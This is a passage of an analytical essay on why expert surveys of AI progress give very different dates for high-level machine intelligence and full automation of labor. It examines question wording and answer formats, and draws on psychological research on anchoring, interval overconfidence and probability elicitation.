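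Respondents can give late dates even when a question asks about one occupation rather than "all occupations". In 2016, respondents who had studied in North America expected a 50% chance that machines could do the job of an AI researcher in 124 years. The figure was 109 years for those who had studied in Asia and 80 for those who had studied in Europe.

| Years until a 50% chance (2016) | Studied in North America | Studied in Asia |
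|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 41 | 31 |
| HLMI (every task) | 74 | 30 |
| AI researcher | 124 | 109 |
| FAOL (every occupation) | 169 | 104 |

A machine that can do every task can do everything an AI researcher does, so that job should be automatable by the time HLMI arrives. Respondents instead predicted that it would become automatable 50 years after HLMI in one column and 79 years after in the other. They appear to have made these forecasts before naming an occupation they expected to be automated late, so being asked for a hard case cannot easily explain the forecasts. Much of the gap between HLMI and FAOL was therefore already present when respondents considered a single occupation.

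The Asian column contains another contradiction, since its date for machines mastering every occupation is five years earlier than its date for AI research, which is one of those occupations. These are averages from small groups, and the difference may be due to sampling or the fitted curves. Still, it suggests that this group's dates for all occupations and for AI research were essentially the same.

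Respondents were judging their own profession here. They know how many different things an AI researcher does in a week, but they may picture a truck driver as someone who only drives. A sample of truck drivers or surgeons might have ordered the dates differently. Laboratory studies of unpacking have examined how naming the parts of something changes judgements of the whole.

### What respondents take an occupation to be

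The remaining explanations concern how respondents understood the questions. AI Impacts tested its questions by having people talk aloud about how they interpreted them. After these sessions, the organisers thought some respondents might count physical work as part of an occupation but not as part of a task. If so, the gap would measure how much longer people expect robotics to take than software.

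If respondents gave late dates because they thought the question required machines to do manual work, physical jobs should have later dates than desk jobs. The 2016 forecasts don't follow that pattern. Truck driving and shop work, both partly physical, had the earliest dates, and AI research, which people do mostly at a computer, had the latest. Surgery, which demands great manual skill, fell in between. Some respondents may still have read the question this way, but the need for manual work cannot be the main reason for the late dates.

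The forecasts fit better with the idea that a task is narrow and an occupation is open-ended. Researchers have to choose which problems are worth working on and notice when a project has gone wrong, without a specification for either. Retail work is more routine. The 2016 survey also asked about a task that comes close to a research job, which was to "routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems" good enough for top journals, including deciding which theorems to prove. Respondents expected this in about 43 years, roughly when they expected HLMI and much sooner than they expected AI researchers to be automated.

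This comparison is suggestive at best, because only 31 people answered the question about theorems and AI research involves more than proving them. Even so, a gap of several decades between the two kinds of research is what we would expect if the word "occupation" made people think of everything a job involves and "task" did not.

#### Feasibility and deployment

Some readers take "full automation of labor" (FAOL) to mean that machines have actually replaced all workers, since the name sounds like a description of an economy. On that reading there would be no puzzle, because businesses can take decades to adopt a technology that already works, and laws or customers may keep people in some jobs indefinitely.

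The definition excludes that reading because it counts an occupation as automatable once machines could be built to do it, even if no one builds them. FAOL could therefore be reached while every truck still has a human driver. The instruction to think about feasibility is the same as for HLMI.

Respondents may have missed the instruction, and the organisers also thought this possible. But this would explain the whole gap between the raw medians only if the typical respondent added 50 years for adoption. The forecasts for retail salespeople, which use the same definition of automatable, are too early to include a delay that long. In the fixed-probabilities format, at least 85% of respondents put the 50% date within 20 years. Adoption might take much longer in medicine or government than in shops, so misreading could still explain part of the gap.

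*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also makes the gap look less strange than it is. It reports that the two medians differ by more than 69 years, but it describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That definition comes from an older survey, and Grace and colleagues say in their paper on the 2016 round that they started from it and made it more demanding. Equalling a typical person in most professions is easier than beating all workers in every occupation, so a large gap between those two milestones would be reasonable, but the ESPAI respondents were not comparing those two.

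### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A survey could vary the wording, the proviso and the earlier questions independently. Two versions of each make eight combinations, and a computer would assign each respondent to one at random. In the versions about tasks, the earlier questions would ask about four specific tasks and then one that the respondent expects machines to master late. ESPAI has in effect used only two of the eight combinations.

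| What the experiment compares | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Versions with and without the proviso | Respondents allow for disruptions to science |
| Versions with and without the earlier questions | Thinking about particular cases changes the date |
| "Every task" and "every occupation", with everything else equal | The words themselves suggest different events or different examples |

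With 1,600 respondents, about as many as in the latest round, each version would go to 200 people, but every comparison in the table would use all 1,600, with 800 on each side. If everyone answered in the fixed-probabilities format, we could compare the share of each group that put the 50% date within 20 years. Random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points between two groups of 800. In 2023, about half of the people in this format put HLMI within 20 years, compared with roughly 15% for FAOL, so a cause responsible for even a quarter of that difference, about nine points, should be detectable.

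The causes may also interact. The earlier questions might lead people to give later dates for occupations but not for tasks, for example because a difficult job is easier to think of than a difficult task. Analysts could detect this by comparing the effect of the earlier questions under the two wordings. That comparison is less precise, so only a difference of about ten points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

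This design tests the earlier questions together, so it cannot separate the effect of consistency from the effect of thinking about the hardest case. Another group of respondents could name an occupation they expect to be automated late, without giving a date for it. If their FAOL dates were as late as those of people who did give a date, attention to the hard case would be the more likely cause. If their dates were much earlier, giving a date for the occupation must affect the FAOL answer. Even then, it would be hard to tell consistency from anchoring.

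Researchers could show another group a definition of HLMI that includes a sentence explaining that doing a whole job counts as a task. If this group gave a much later date for HLMI, that would mean other respondents had been thinking of something narrower. Researchers could also ask the same people both questions and point out that one milestone seems to imply the other. Respondents who then changed an answer had probably meant the same event in both answers, and those who defended the gap could explain the difference they saw.

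### Which date people quote

The abstracts of both papers by Grace and colleagues give the FAOL result next to the HLMI result, and Adamczewski merges the two milestones into one estimate. But writers who cite the survey often leave out FAOL. One informal list of examples has five works from 2024 that report only the HLMI result, and one earlier magazine article that mentions the gap between the two results. The five include a philosophy article on catastrophic risk, an economics paper on interest rates and a psychology study of people's willingness to use AI for self-improvement. These examples are not a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of all citing papers leave FAOL out. But the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, has been reported alone in fields whose readers are unlikely to know that another one exists.

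There are reasonable grounds for preferring HLMI. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question in 2023, and its 50% date depends less on extrapolation. It also agrees better with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues list several judgement-based forecasts of general or transformative AI, including those of the forecasting platform Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety. The forecasts made in the years around their survey have 50% dates between 2039 and 2060. The HLMI date of 2047 is within that range, while the FAOL date of 2116 is more than 50 years after it.

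A third estimate in ESPAI also supports the earlier date. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had moved towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years in 2023, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. But the calculation ignores any acceleration and treats each area separately, so it doesn't show when the slowest area will reach human-level performance. The outside forecasts are limited evidence too. Most answer questions about general AI that don't first make the forecaster think of the job that will be hardest to automate, so whatever leads people to give early dates for HLMI may also affect these forecasts.

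## Laboratory experiments on answering with a probability or a quantity

Nobody knows when machines will outperform people at every task, so surveys of AI researchers cannot show whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format gives more accurate dates. Psychologists and decision analysts have compared the two formats using quantities whose values they already knew or would learn within months. The quantity need not be a date. For example, asking for the chance that Burma has at most 60 million inhabitants corresponds to the fixed-years format, while asking for a number that Burma's population has a 75% chance of not exceeding corresponds to the fixed-probabilities format.

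### Accuracy and reliability

Decision analysts sometimes use a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector. The participant compares a bet that the wheel will stop on the colour with a bet that an unknown quantity lies below some value. Abbas and colleagues (2008) tested two ways of matching the bets in *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*. One kept the wheel fixed and varied the value, while the other kept the value fixed and varied the probability. Keeping the value fixed gave slightly but consistently better results. Answers were more accurate and more precise, and they more often rose when they should have. This method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it.

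This only weakly favours the format that produced 2057 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) over the one that produced 2040. A slight advantage in accuracy on ordinary quantities is little help in judging which of two dates is right when one is twice as far away as the other. Comparing bets also differs from typing numbers into a form.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. For *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,147 people online and had them forecast real quantities in five surveys. One question was about the value of the US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In one format, participants divided 100% among five ranges, from "less than 80" to "greater than or equal to 95". In the other, they gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.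 Each person answered two sets of six questions in the first survey and the same two sets in the last, with the formats reversed.

Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed probabilities because that format measured people's skill more reliably. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who score well on some questions also score well on the others. Alpha ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 with fixed probabilities and from 0.06 to 0.56 with fixed ranges. The correlation between accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

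Forecasts can be reliable in this sense even if the dates are far off, just as a bathroom scale that adds three kilograms to everyone still ranks people correctly by weight. Zhu and colleagues also had to score the two formats with different formulas, and they found in simulations that the scoring explained part of the difference. When the outcome was close to what people expected, the scores for fixed ranges bunched together, so good and poor forecasters looked alike. When the outcome was a surprise, only poor forecasters who had put extreme probabilities in the wrong place could get a perfect score. The experiment is therefore a good reason to use fixed probabilities when looking for talented forecasters, but it doesn't show that a group's 50% date is more accurate in that format.

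In both experiments, people made more mistakes with fixed probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a later preprint of the same study, reports both more errors and more signs of confusion in that format. Some people entered their five values in descending order. Others entered numbers that rose and then fell, perhaps because they thought they were drawing the heights of a bell curve. These findings make it less likely that the gap among AI researchers is mainly due to people misunderstanding the fixed-years format, although AI researchers should find either format easier than the general public.

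#### Experiments on dates

Grace and colleagues cite a conference paper by Joe Tidwell, Thomas Wallsten and Don Moore, and a 2016 article by Wallsten and others, as earlier evidence that the formats produce different answers. Tidwell's dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, deals with forecasts of when events will happen, so it is closer to questions about solution dates than the experiments on currencies and populations are. It examines which dates to put in the questions and how to turn the answers into curves.

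Tidwell found that individual forecasts were most accurate when everyone judged the same dates, while group forecasts were most accurate when the dates varied at random from person to person. One set of dates can distort everyone's answers in the same direction, and averaging the answers does not remove that distortion. If the dates vary, some of the distortions cancel. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) shows everyone in the fixed-years format the same dates for a given question, so its averages keep any distortion those dates cause.

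In the dissertation, gamma curves matched people's answers more closely than exponential curves, which have only one adjustable number, but the exponential curves gave more accurate forecasts. The gamma curves' extra flexibility seems to have made them reproduce errors in the answers. When an event happened long after the last date in the questions, accuracy depended heavily on the choice of curve, and Tidwell warns against treating such forecasts as the crowd's beliefs. The same warning applies to the fixed-years 50% date for full automation of labor (FAOL).

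### Intervals that are too narrow

A respondent who gives a 10% date and a 90% date has also given an interval that should contain the true date with 80% probability. For Ines, the invented interpretability researcher, this interval runs from 6 to 46 years. Psychologists have studied such intervals for decades and usually found them too narrow.

In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) asked participants questions such as the year of the first hot air balloon flight. Participants gave a low and a high estimate so that they were, for example, 80% sure the answer lay between them. The right answer fell in that range far less often than their stated confidence implied. People were much less overconfident when they chose between two possible answers. *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration* notes that researchers have also found that people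 give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast real events.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, tested whether the narrowness comes from people's beliefs or from the act of producing an interval. Twenty students each saw 120 randomly chosen countries and typed the smallest interval that they were 50%, 75% or 100% certain contained the population. Another twenty students each saw the intervals from one student in the first group and gave the probability that each interval contained the true population. The second group then produced their own intervals for the same countries, so the researchers could compare the two ways of answering within the same person.

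Hansson and colleagues report that producing intervals led to much more overconfidence than judging them, as they had predicted. If the two tasks drew equally well on the same beliefs, both should reveal the same degree of overconfidence. *Subjective Probability Intervals* (Winman, Hansson and Juslin, 2004) describes two further experiments by the same researchers, in which overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the intervals instead of producing them.

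#### How a small sample produces a narrow interval

Hansson and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call naive sampling. To estimate the population of Burma, someone recalls a few similar countries, perhaps others in Asia, and treats them as if they represented the whole group.

Suppose a person estimating Burma's population recalls three other countries and uses the smallest and largest of their populations as the limits of a 100% interval. If the three are a random selection, Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in size among the four countries. The supposedly certain interval contains Burma's population only if Burma ranks second or third, which happens half the time. Hansson and colleagues got the same figure when they simulated the process with a list of 188 countries.

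Now suppose someone else judges this interval by recalling three other countries and counting how many fall inside it. On average about half will, so answers reached this way will average roughly 50%, which is about right. Small samples make probabilities vary a lot from one judgment to the next but don't push them strongly in one direction, whereas they make intervals consistently too narrow.

The effect is smaller for less extreme intervals but still large. With four recalled examples and a bell-shaped distribution, an interval meant to contain half of the true values contains 39%, even if it is centred correctly. A small sample is usually off-centre as well, which reduces the share to 34%. Juslin, Winman and Hansson developed this account further in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), arguing that people accurately describe the examples they remember and err only in assuming that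 a few examples resemble the whole.

#### What narrow intervals would do to dates

If the fixed-probabilities format makes intervals too narrow, respondents will put the 10% date too late and the 90% date too early. Ines might answer 12, 20 and 33 years instead of 6, 20 and 46. The curve fitted to her answers would still cross 50% near 20 years.

For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities format instead made both the 10% date and the 50% date earlier. Narrow intervals cannot have caused either difference.

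The laboratory results fit the survey on subjective experience in AI systems better. In that survey, the formats gave roughly the same date at 50%, but the fixed-probabilities group gave a slightly later 10% date and an earlier 90% date. Narrow intervals may have contributed to both differences, although the lack of a "never" option could by itself explain the earlier 90% date.

For FAOL, the formats gave nearly the same 10% date but differed more at higher probabilities. This could happen if something besides narrow intervals made all the dates earlier, and the narrowing partly cancelled that effect at 10% and added to it at 90%.

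In the blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron interprets the research as showing that no mathematical correction for the narrowness, such as stretching each person's curve, will work consistently, because the problem is psychological. He thinks some changes to how people go about the task might help a lot. Even a perfect correction for narrowness would not change the disagreement about the 50% date.

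### Probabilities that respond too little to the horizon

In the fixed-years format, the corresponding error would be to change the probability too little when the number of years changes. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in each three-month period, provided it has not happened already. The chance is then 10% within three months and 19% within six. If one group of forecasters answers 15% for three months and another answers 15% for six, neither answer is obviously wrong by itself, but together they imply that the event has no chance of happening in the second three months.

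Such a weak response makes the curve rise too slowly, but whether this leads to late dates depends on the horizon at which the answers are correct. In the table, Ines's answer is correct at a particular horizon, and her probabilities change only half as much as they should as the horizon moves away from it. Each 50% date comes from a gamma curve fitted to the three answers in the same row.

| Where Ines's answer is right | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years | 50% date on the fitted curve |
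|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every horizon | 21% | 50% | 92% | 20 years |
| Today, when the chance is 0% | 10.5% | 25% | 46% | about 55 years |
| At 10 years | 21% | 35.5% | 56.5% | about 39 years |
| At 20 years | 35.5% | 50% | 71% | about 20 years |
| At 50 years | 56.5% | 71% | 92% | between 7 and 8 years |

In the third row, for example, Ines correctly gives 21% for 10 years. Her probability should rise by 29 points to reach 50% at 20 years, but it rises by only 14.5, to 35.5%. The fitted 50% date nearly doubles, although her view of the next 10 years has not changed. In the last row she responds just as weakly, but the fitted date falls from 20 years to less than 8, because her answer is right for the distant future and too high for every earlier date.

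A weak response therefore predicts later dates only if people's probabilities are about right for the near future, or for today. Linear interpolation between the median HLMI answers in the fixed-probabilities format gives chances of about 23%, 50% and 77% for 10, 20 and 40 years. The median answers in the fixed-years format were lower at every horizon, at 10%, 30% and 50%, so the two groups' answers cannot have matched even at 10 years. The fixed-years answers look more like the second row of the table, in which the respondent starts from the fact that the event has not happened and adjusts too little.

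The fixed-years answers do respond to the horizon, rising by 40 points between 10 and 40 years, compared with 54 for the other group. ESPAI shows each respondent all the horizons for a question, which should help them notice that a longer period needs a higher probability. A survey that showed each person only one horizon might find a smaller rise.

Narrow intervals fit the same description. Someone who answers 12 and 33 years for a 10% and a 90% chance has changed the year too little in response to a large change in probability. A weak response to the number on the form makes the curve too flat in the fixed-years format and too steep in the fixed-probabilities format, so the two curves should cross. They seem to cross near 50% for subjective experience, but the medians for HLMI show no crossing, so something else must have shifted one whole curve.

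#### Turning a work estimate around

Estimates of working time can have the same problem, even when they don't involve probabilities. An editor who checks 10 pages an hour can estimate how long 20 pages will take or how many pages she will finish in two hours. Suppose she responds too weakly to the number she is given and has a moderately long job in mind. She might estimate three hours for 20 pages, which makes her seem slower than she is, but 30 pages in two hours, which makes her seem faster. With a job of 200 pages or a period of 20 hours, the errors would be reversed.

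For research forecasts, the analogy suggests that asking about a short fixed period should produce optimistic answers, and asking about a long one pessimistic answers. The HLMI answers don't fit this pattern, because the fixed-years group was already more pessimistic at 10 years. The analogy is also loose, because finishing half the pages is useful progress, while a half-solved research problem still counts as unsolved in a survey about solution dates.

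### The cases and reasons that come to mind

A question format could shift the whole curve if it changed what people think about before they answer. The naive sampling model describes one way this could happen, but Hansson and colleagues did not test it on research problems.

Suppose a researcher recalls six old problems in her field. Three took 10, 20 and 30 years to solve, and the other three have been open for 40 years. If she is asked for the chance that a new problem will be solved within 20 years, she can use all six cases. Two of them were solved in that time, so she answers 33%, and she would reach 50% only at 30 years. If she is instead asked for the number of years that corresponds to a 50% chance, she has to think of how long problems took to solve, and the open ones have no such time yet. If she leaves them out, the middle case took 20 years, so she answers 20 years.

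This explanation predicts the direction seen among AI researchers at every point on the curve. It also explains why experiments on countries might not show the effect, since every country has a population that someone could recall. Researchers could test it by giving everyone the same list of old problems, some solved and some open. If the explanation is right, adding open problems to the list should lower the fixed-years probabilities but barely change the years given in the other format.

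Reasons may affect people's answers as much as cases do. If some people are asked for the chance that a 60-year-old woman will live to 85, and others for the chance that she will die by then, the two answers should add up to 100%. But the first group may think first of healthy relatives, and the second of heart disease. If the reasons that come first make the others harder to recall, both answers will be too high, and the first group will expect her to live longer than the second group does.

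The equivalent for a research problem would be to ask either for the chance that somebody will have solved it within 20 years or for the chance that it will still be unsolved. ESPAI uses only the first wording. If the wording alone determined which reasons respondents thought of first, those given the fixed-years format should think first of ways to solve the problem, and the dates inferred from their answers should be early rather than late.

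This explanation predicts late dates only with a further assumption. Perhaps people who see "within 20 years" start from the present, when the problem is unsolved, and first recall reasons it might stay that way. People asked for the year when a solution becomes 50% likely may assume that such a year exists and start by imagining how the problem will be solved. This is plausible, but the prediction depends mostly on the added assumption. A survey could check it by asking some respondents for the chance that the problem will still be unsolved after 20 years. If people already think of obstacles first under the usual wording, the new wording should change the implied date very little.

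### Comparing the predictions

The table shows whether each mechanism would move the fixed-years dates earlier or later relative to the fixed-probabilities dates. The last two rows show the raw medians from the surveys of AI researchers.

| Mechanism or survey result | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow in the fixed-probabilities format | Earlier | No change | Later |
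| Weak response to the horizon, starting from today | Later | Later | Later |
| Weak response to the horizon, with the answer right near the 50% date | Earlier | Little change | Later |
| Open problems left out in the fixed-probabilities format | Later | Later | Later |
| Obstacles recalled first in the fixed-years format | Later | Later | Later |
| Observed for HLMI in 2023 | Later | Later | Beyond the last year in the question |
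| Observed for subjective experience | Slightly earlier | No clear difference | Later |

Three mechanisms predict the result for HLMI, and the surveys cannot distinguish between them. None predicts the result for subjective experience unless its effect was much weaker there. Open problems might have mattered less in that survey because respondents are unlikely to have had in mind a list of earlier attempts to create machine experience. But that explanation comes after the fact and would need its own test. The numbers printed on the form could also have pulled answers up or down, a possibility that anchoring experiments address.

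### Questions with known answers

A student who misjudges the population of Burma has failed to remember or infer something that other people know, but nobody can yet know when an open research problem will be solved. Two experts may give the same wrong date because they rely on the same few precedents, and averaging their answers won't remove that error. In the naive sampling model, different people recall different countries, so their errors partly cancel when averaged.

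Psychologists can also measure overconfidence by counting when the answers are known. In the experiment by Hansson and colleagues, each student produced 40 intervals at each level of confidence, so the researchers could count how many contained the true population. Solving one alignment problem would give a single observation, perhaps after decades. A forecast of a 50% chance of a solution by 2045 would be compatible with a solution in 2035 and with no solution by 2055.

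Forecasting real quantities is closer to predicting when research problems will be solved, but the rouble question had advantages that questions about research lack. Participants could look up the current exchange rate, and they knew there would be a rate on the chosen day. The five ranges also covered every possible outcome, which ESPAI's horizons do not.

An experiment on the history of mathematics could come closer still. Researchers could describe obscure problems, some of them still open, and give the year each was posed. They could then ask people who don't know the outcomes either for the chance that each problem was solved within 20, 50 and 100 years, or for the years by which the chance of a solution reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The answers would show which format is more accurate for times to solution, and whether including unsolved problems widens the gap between the formats. The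 participants would still be judging precisely stated problems, though, and research goals in AI safety are often not stated precisely.

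## Experiments on anchors, answer options and earlier questions

A survey can influence people's answers by showing them a number first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe spinning a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

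Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a later anchoring experiment with 6,344 people in 36 samples, as part of *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. Before estimating the distance from San Francisco to New York, some participants read that it is longer than 1,500 miles, and others that it is shorter than 6,000. On this question and three similar ones, the two groups' average estimates differed by more than one standard deviation, a larger effect than in the original study. Both statements were true, so people could reasonably have learned something from them. Such learning can't explain the wheel result, because a random number gives no information about Africa.

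Tversky and Kahneman also compared the two answer formats directly. One group considered 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, and gave either a low value that they thought the true figure had a 10% chance of falling below or a high value that they thought it had a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median answers and gave the odds that the true figure was above each low value or below each high one. If the formats were interchangeable, the second group would have answered 9 to 1, or 90%, but their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%.

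Tversky and Kahneman thought that people asked for a quantity start from their best estimate, that people asked for a probability start from even odds or from the value in the question, and that both then adjust too little. Outcomes that the group asked for quantities considered 10% likely happened 24% of the time, so that group was overconfident. The group asked for probabilities gave outcomes an average chance of 34%, and 26% of them happened.

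Starting from even odds cannot explain the gap between the two question formats in ESPAI's 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It would raise any probability below 50%, but the fixed-years group gave HLMI a lower chance within 10 years than the fixed-probabilities group's answers imply. The percentages printed in the fixed-probabilities format cannot explain the gap either. That group's median answers for 10%, 50% and 90% were 5, 20 and 50 years, so a pull towards the numbers 10, 50 and 90 would have made its dates later and narrowed the gap.

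The years printed in the fixed-years format are a better candidate. Someone who vaguely expects HLMI in 15 years may think of it as further away after seeing a form that lists years up to 40. To test this, a survey would have to randomly assign respondents to different horizons.

### How the form divides the future

When a form lists several outcomes and asks for the probability of each, people seem to start with equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found this bias in five studies covering separate events and ranges of a continuous quantity. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject.

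Suppose one form offers three answers for when researchers will solve a problem: before 2035, from 2035 to 2049, and later or never. Another offers before 2050, from 2050 to 2074, and later or never. A respondent with no opinion who gives each option a one-third probability puts the chance of a solution before 2050 at 67% on the first form and 33% on the second. Real respondents know something about the problem and would move away from equal probabilities, but if they don't move far enough, part of that difference will remain.

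The horizons in ESPAI's fixed-years format mark off ranges, even though respondents aren't asked to divide 100% among them. The HLMI question's horizons of 10, 20 and 40 years create four ranges, counting "later or never" as the last. A respondent with no opinion who gave each range an equal share would report cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%, which would put their 50% date at the second horizon, whatever year that was.

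This bias doesn't explain why the fixed-years format gives later dates. For HLMI, the fixed-probabilities answers already imply almost equal shares, so the bias would hardly have changed the probabilities, yet the fixed-years medians were much lower. For full automation of labor (FAOL), where the fixed-years medians never rose above 10%, a pull towards equal shares would have raised the probabilities and made the dates earlier. If the bias affected these answers, another effect outweighed it.

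### Naming routes and naming steps

In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) asked Stanford undergraduates about causes of death. Some estimated the chance that a death was due to natural causes, and their average was 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when the researchers asked about accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

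Naming the parts did not always improve accuracy. More than 90% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes, so asking separate questions made the total for natural causes more accurate and the total for unnatural causes less accurate.

Support theory explains these results by assuming that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a level of support, s, which depends on the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)). "Heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" covers the same deaths as "a natural cause", but it can have more support because it reminds people of cases they might otherwise overlook. The comparison of 58% with 73% measures the effect of adding up separate answers, and listing the parts in a single question may have a smaller effect.

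Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus Atypical Unpacking* that listing unusual examples of an event could make it seem less likely, perhaps because people then thought about weak cases instead of strong ones.

Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, asked people how long everyday tasks would take, including holiday shopping, formatting a document and preparing food. People who first listed the parts of the task gave longer estimates, and in several experiments these were also more accurate. The effect was larger for tasks with more parts.

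These two findings would move a solution date in opposite directions. Naming the different ways an event could happen can make it seem likelier, which would bring the date closer, while naming the steps in a job makes the job seem longer, which would push the date back. The findings are compatible because either heart disease or cancer is enough to cause a death, whereas dinner requires both shopping for ingredients and cooking them. In both experiments people thought of more parts and judged the total to be larger, but the total was a probability in one and a number of hours in the other.

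If a survey reminded Ines, the invented interpretability researcher, that somebody might solve her problem by finding better ways to read existing models, building models that are easier to understand, or having AI systems do the research, she would probably raise her probability of a solution in the next 20 years. If the survey instead reminded her that a solution requires a theory, a working method and successful tests on the largest models, she would probably expect it to take longer. Both predictions are only inferences, because neither experiment involved research problems.

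Bets on marbles show the same difference between alternatives and requirements. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between a bet that won half the time and a bet on drawing marbles from a bag, with each marble put back before the next draw. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red to the even bet, although it wins only 48% of the time. But most preferred the even bet to a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. People seem to overestimate the chance that every step will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of several routes will. If so, thinking carefully about steps should make estimated solution dates later, and thinking carefully about routes should make them earlier.

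Steps can also make an event seem more likely if they form a plausible story. *odds guessing experiment* (2008), a blog post, repeats two examples from experiments that Tversky and Kahneman ran in the early 1980s. In one, a group of forecasting experts gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group gave a 0.47% chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland, although two events can't be more likely together than one of them alone. In the other example, one group gave a 2.2% chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and another gave a 3.1% chance of an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

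The invasion is an extra requirement, but it also gives a reason for the suspension, so people may have treated it as a route to the suspension. A survey that describes a breakthrough and then asks for the date of a full solution might have the same effect, even if the breakthrough is only one of several requirements. The effect of naming a part therefore depends on whether it makes respondents think of a way to succeed or of work still to be done. A survey could test this for a research problem by giving one random group a list of possible routes, another a list of required steps, and a third no list.

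### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, found a far larger effect when it changed the answer scale. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament on existential risk, held from June to October 2022, for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and 2% that AI would cause its extinction by then.

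In a follow-up survey, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". It first gave them ten example probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10,000,000 for a newborn becoming US president. The median estimate was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

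In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard describes the first change as a factor of 750,000. This is correct, since 5% is 1 in 20, and 15 million divided by 20 is 750,000. The factor for AI is 600,000.

The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds or the examples caused the drop. Percentages may encourage large answers because people rarely use them for tiny chances, and many people would type 1% to mean "almost impossible". But rounding up to 1% can't explain a median of 5%, because at least half the respondents had typed 5% or more. The examples may have helped people compare very small risks, but they may also have acted as anchors, and the new median was close to the chance of a newborn becoming president. Showing the same examples as percentages to one random group and as odds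 to another would separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples.

Neither median is known to be accurate. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the risks beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still change an estimate by a factor of 750. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reply to FRI's plans for further research, suggests recalculating the tournament forecasts with less weight on people who handle small probabilities poorly.

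For solution dates, the change of scale would probably affect sceptics' answers most. A researcher who thinks a problem has almost no chance of being solved within 10 years might type 1% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on the other. Either answer would leave a group's median 50% date unchanged if most people's probabilities are far from zero. Answers near the middle of the scale also have much less room to change by a large factor, because a 50% chance can at most double.

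### Three scenarios for 2030

In November 2025, a dispute arose over the answer options in FRI's own survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). FRI regularly collects forecasts from the panel's more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each scenario as "best matching" what had happened by then.

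Even in the slow scenario, AI systems could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person around eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI wrote novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and did years of research in days or weeks.

Bouchard objected that the form offered no scenario with little or no progress, so the three descriptions could anchor respondents on high expectations. Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI, replied that "best matching" also covered a future with less progress than the slow scenario. He thought most of the capabilities in that scenario were close to what already existed in 2025. He added that other questions in the survey allowed very low answers, and that strong anchoring should have made the answers to those questions conflict with the scenario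 answers. The average expert had assigned only 28% to the slow scenario, so the panel did not seem to regard it as a high bar.

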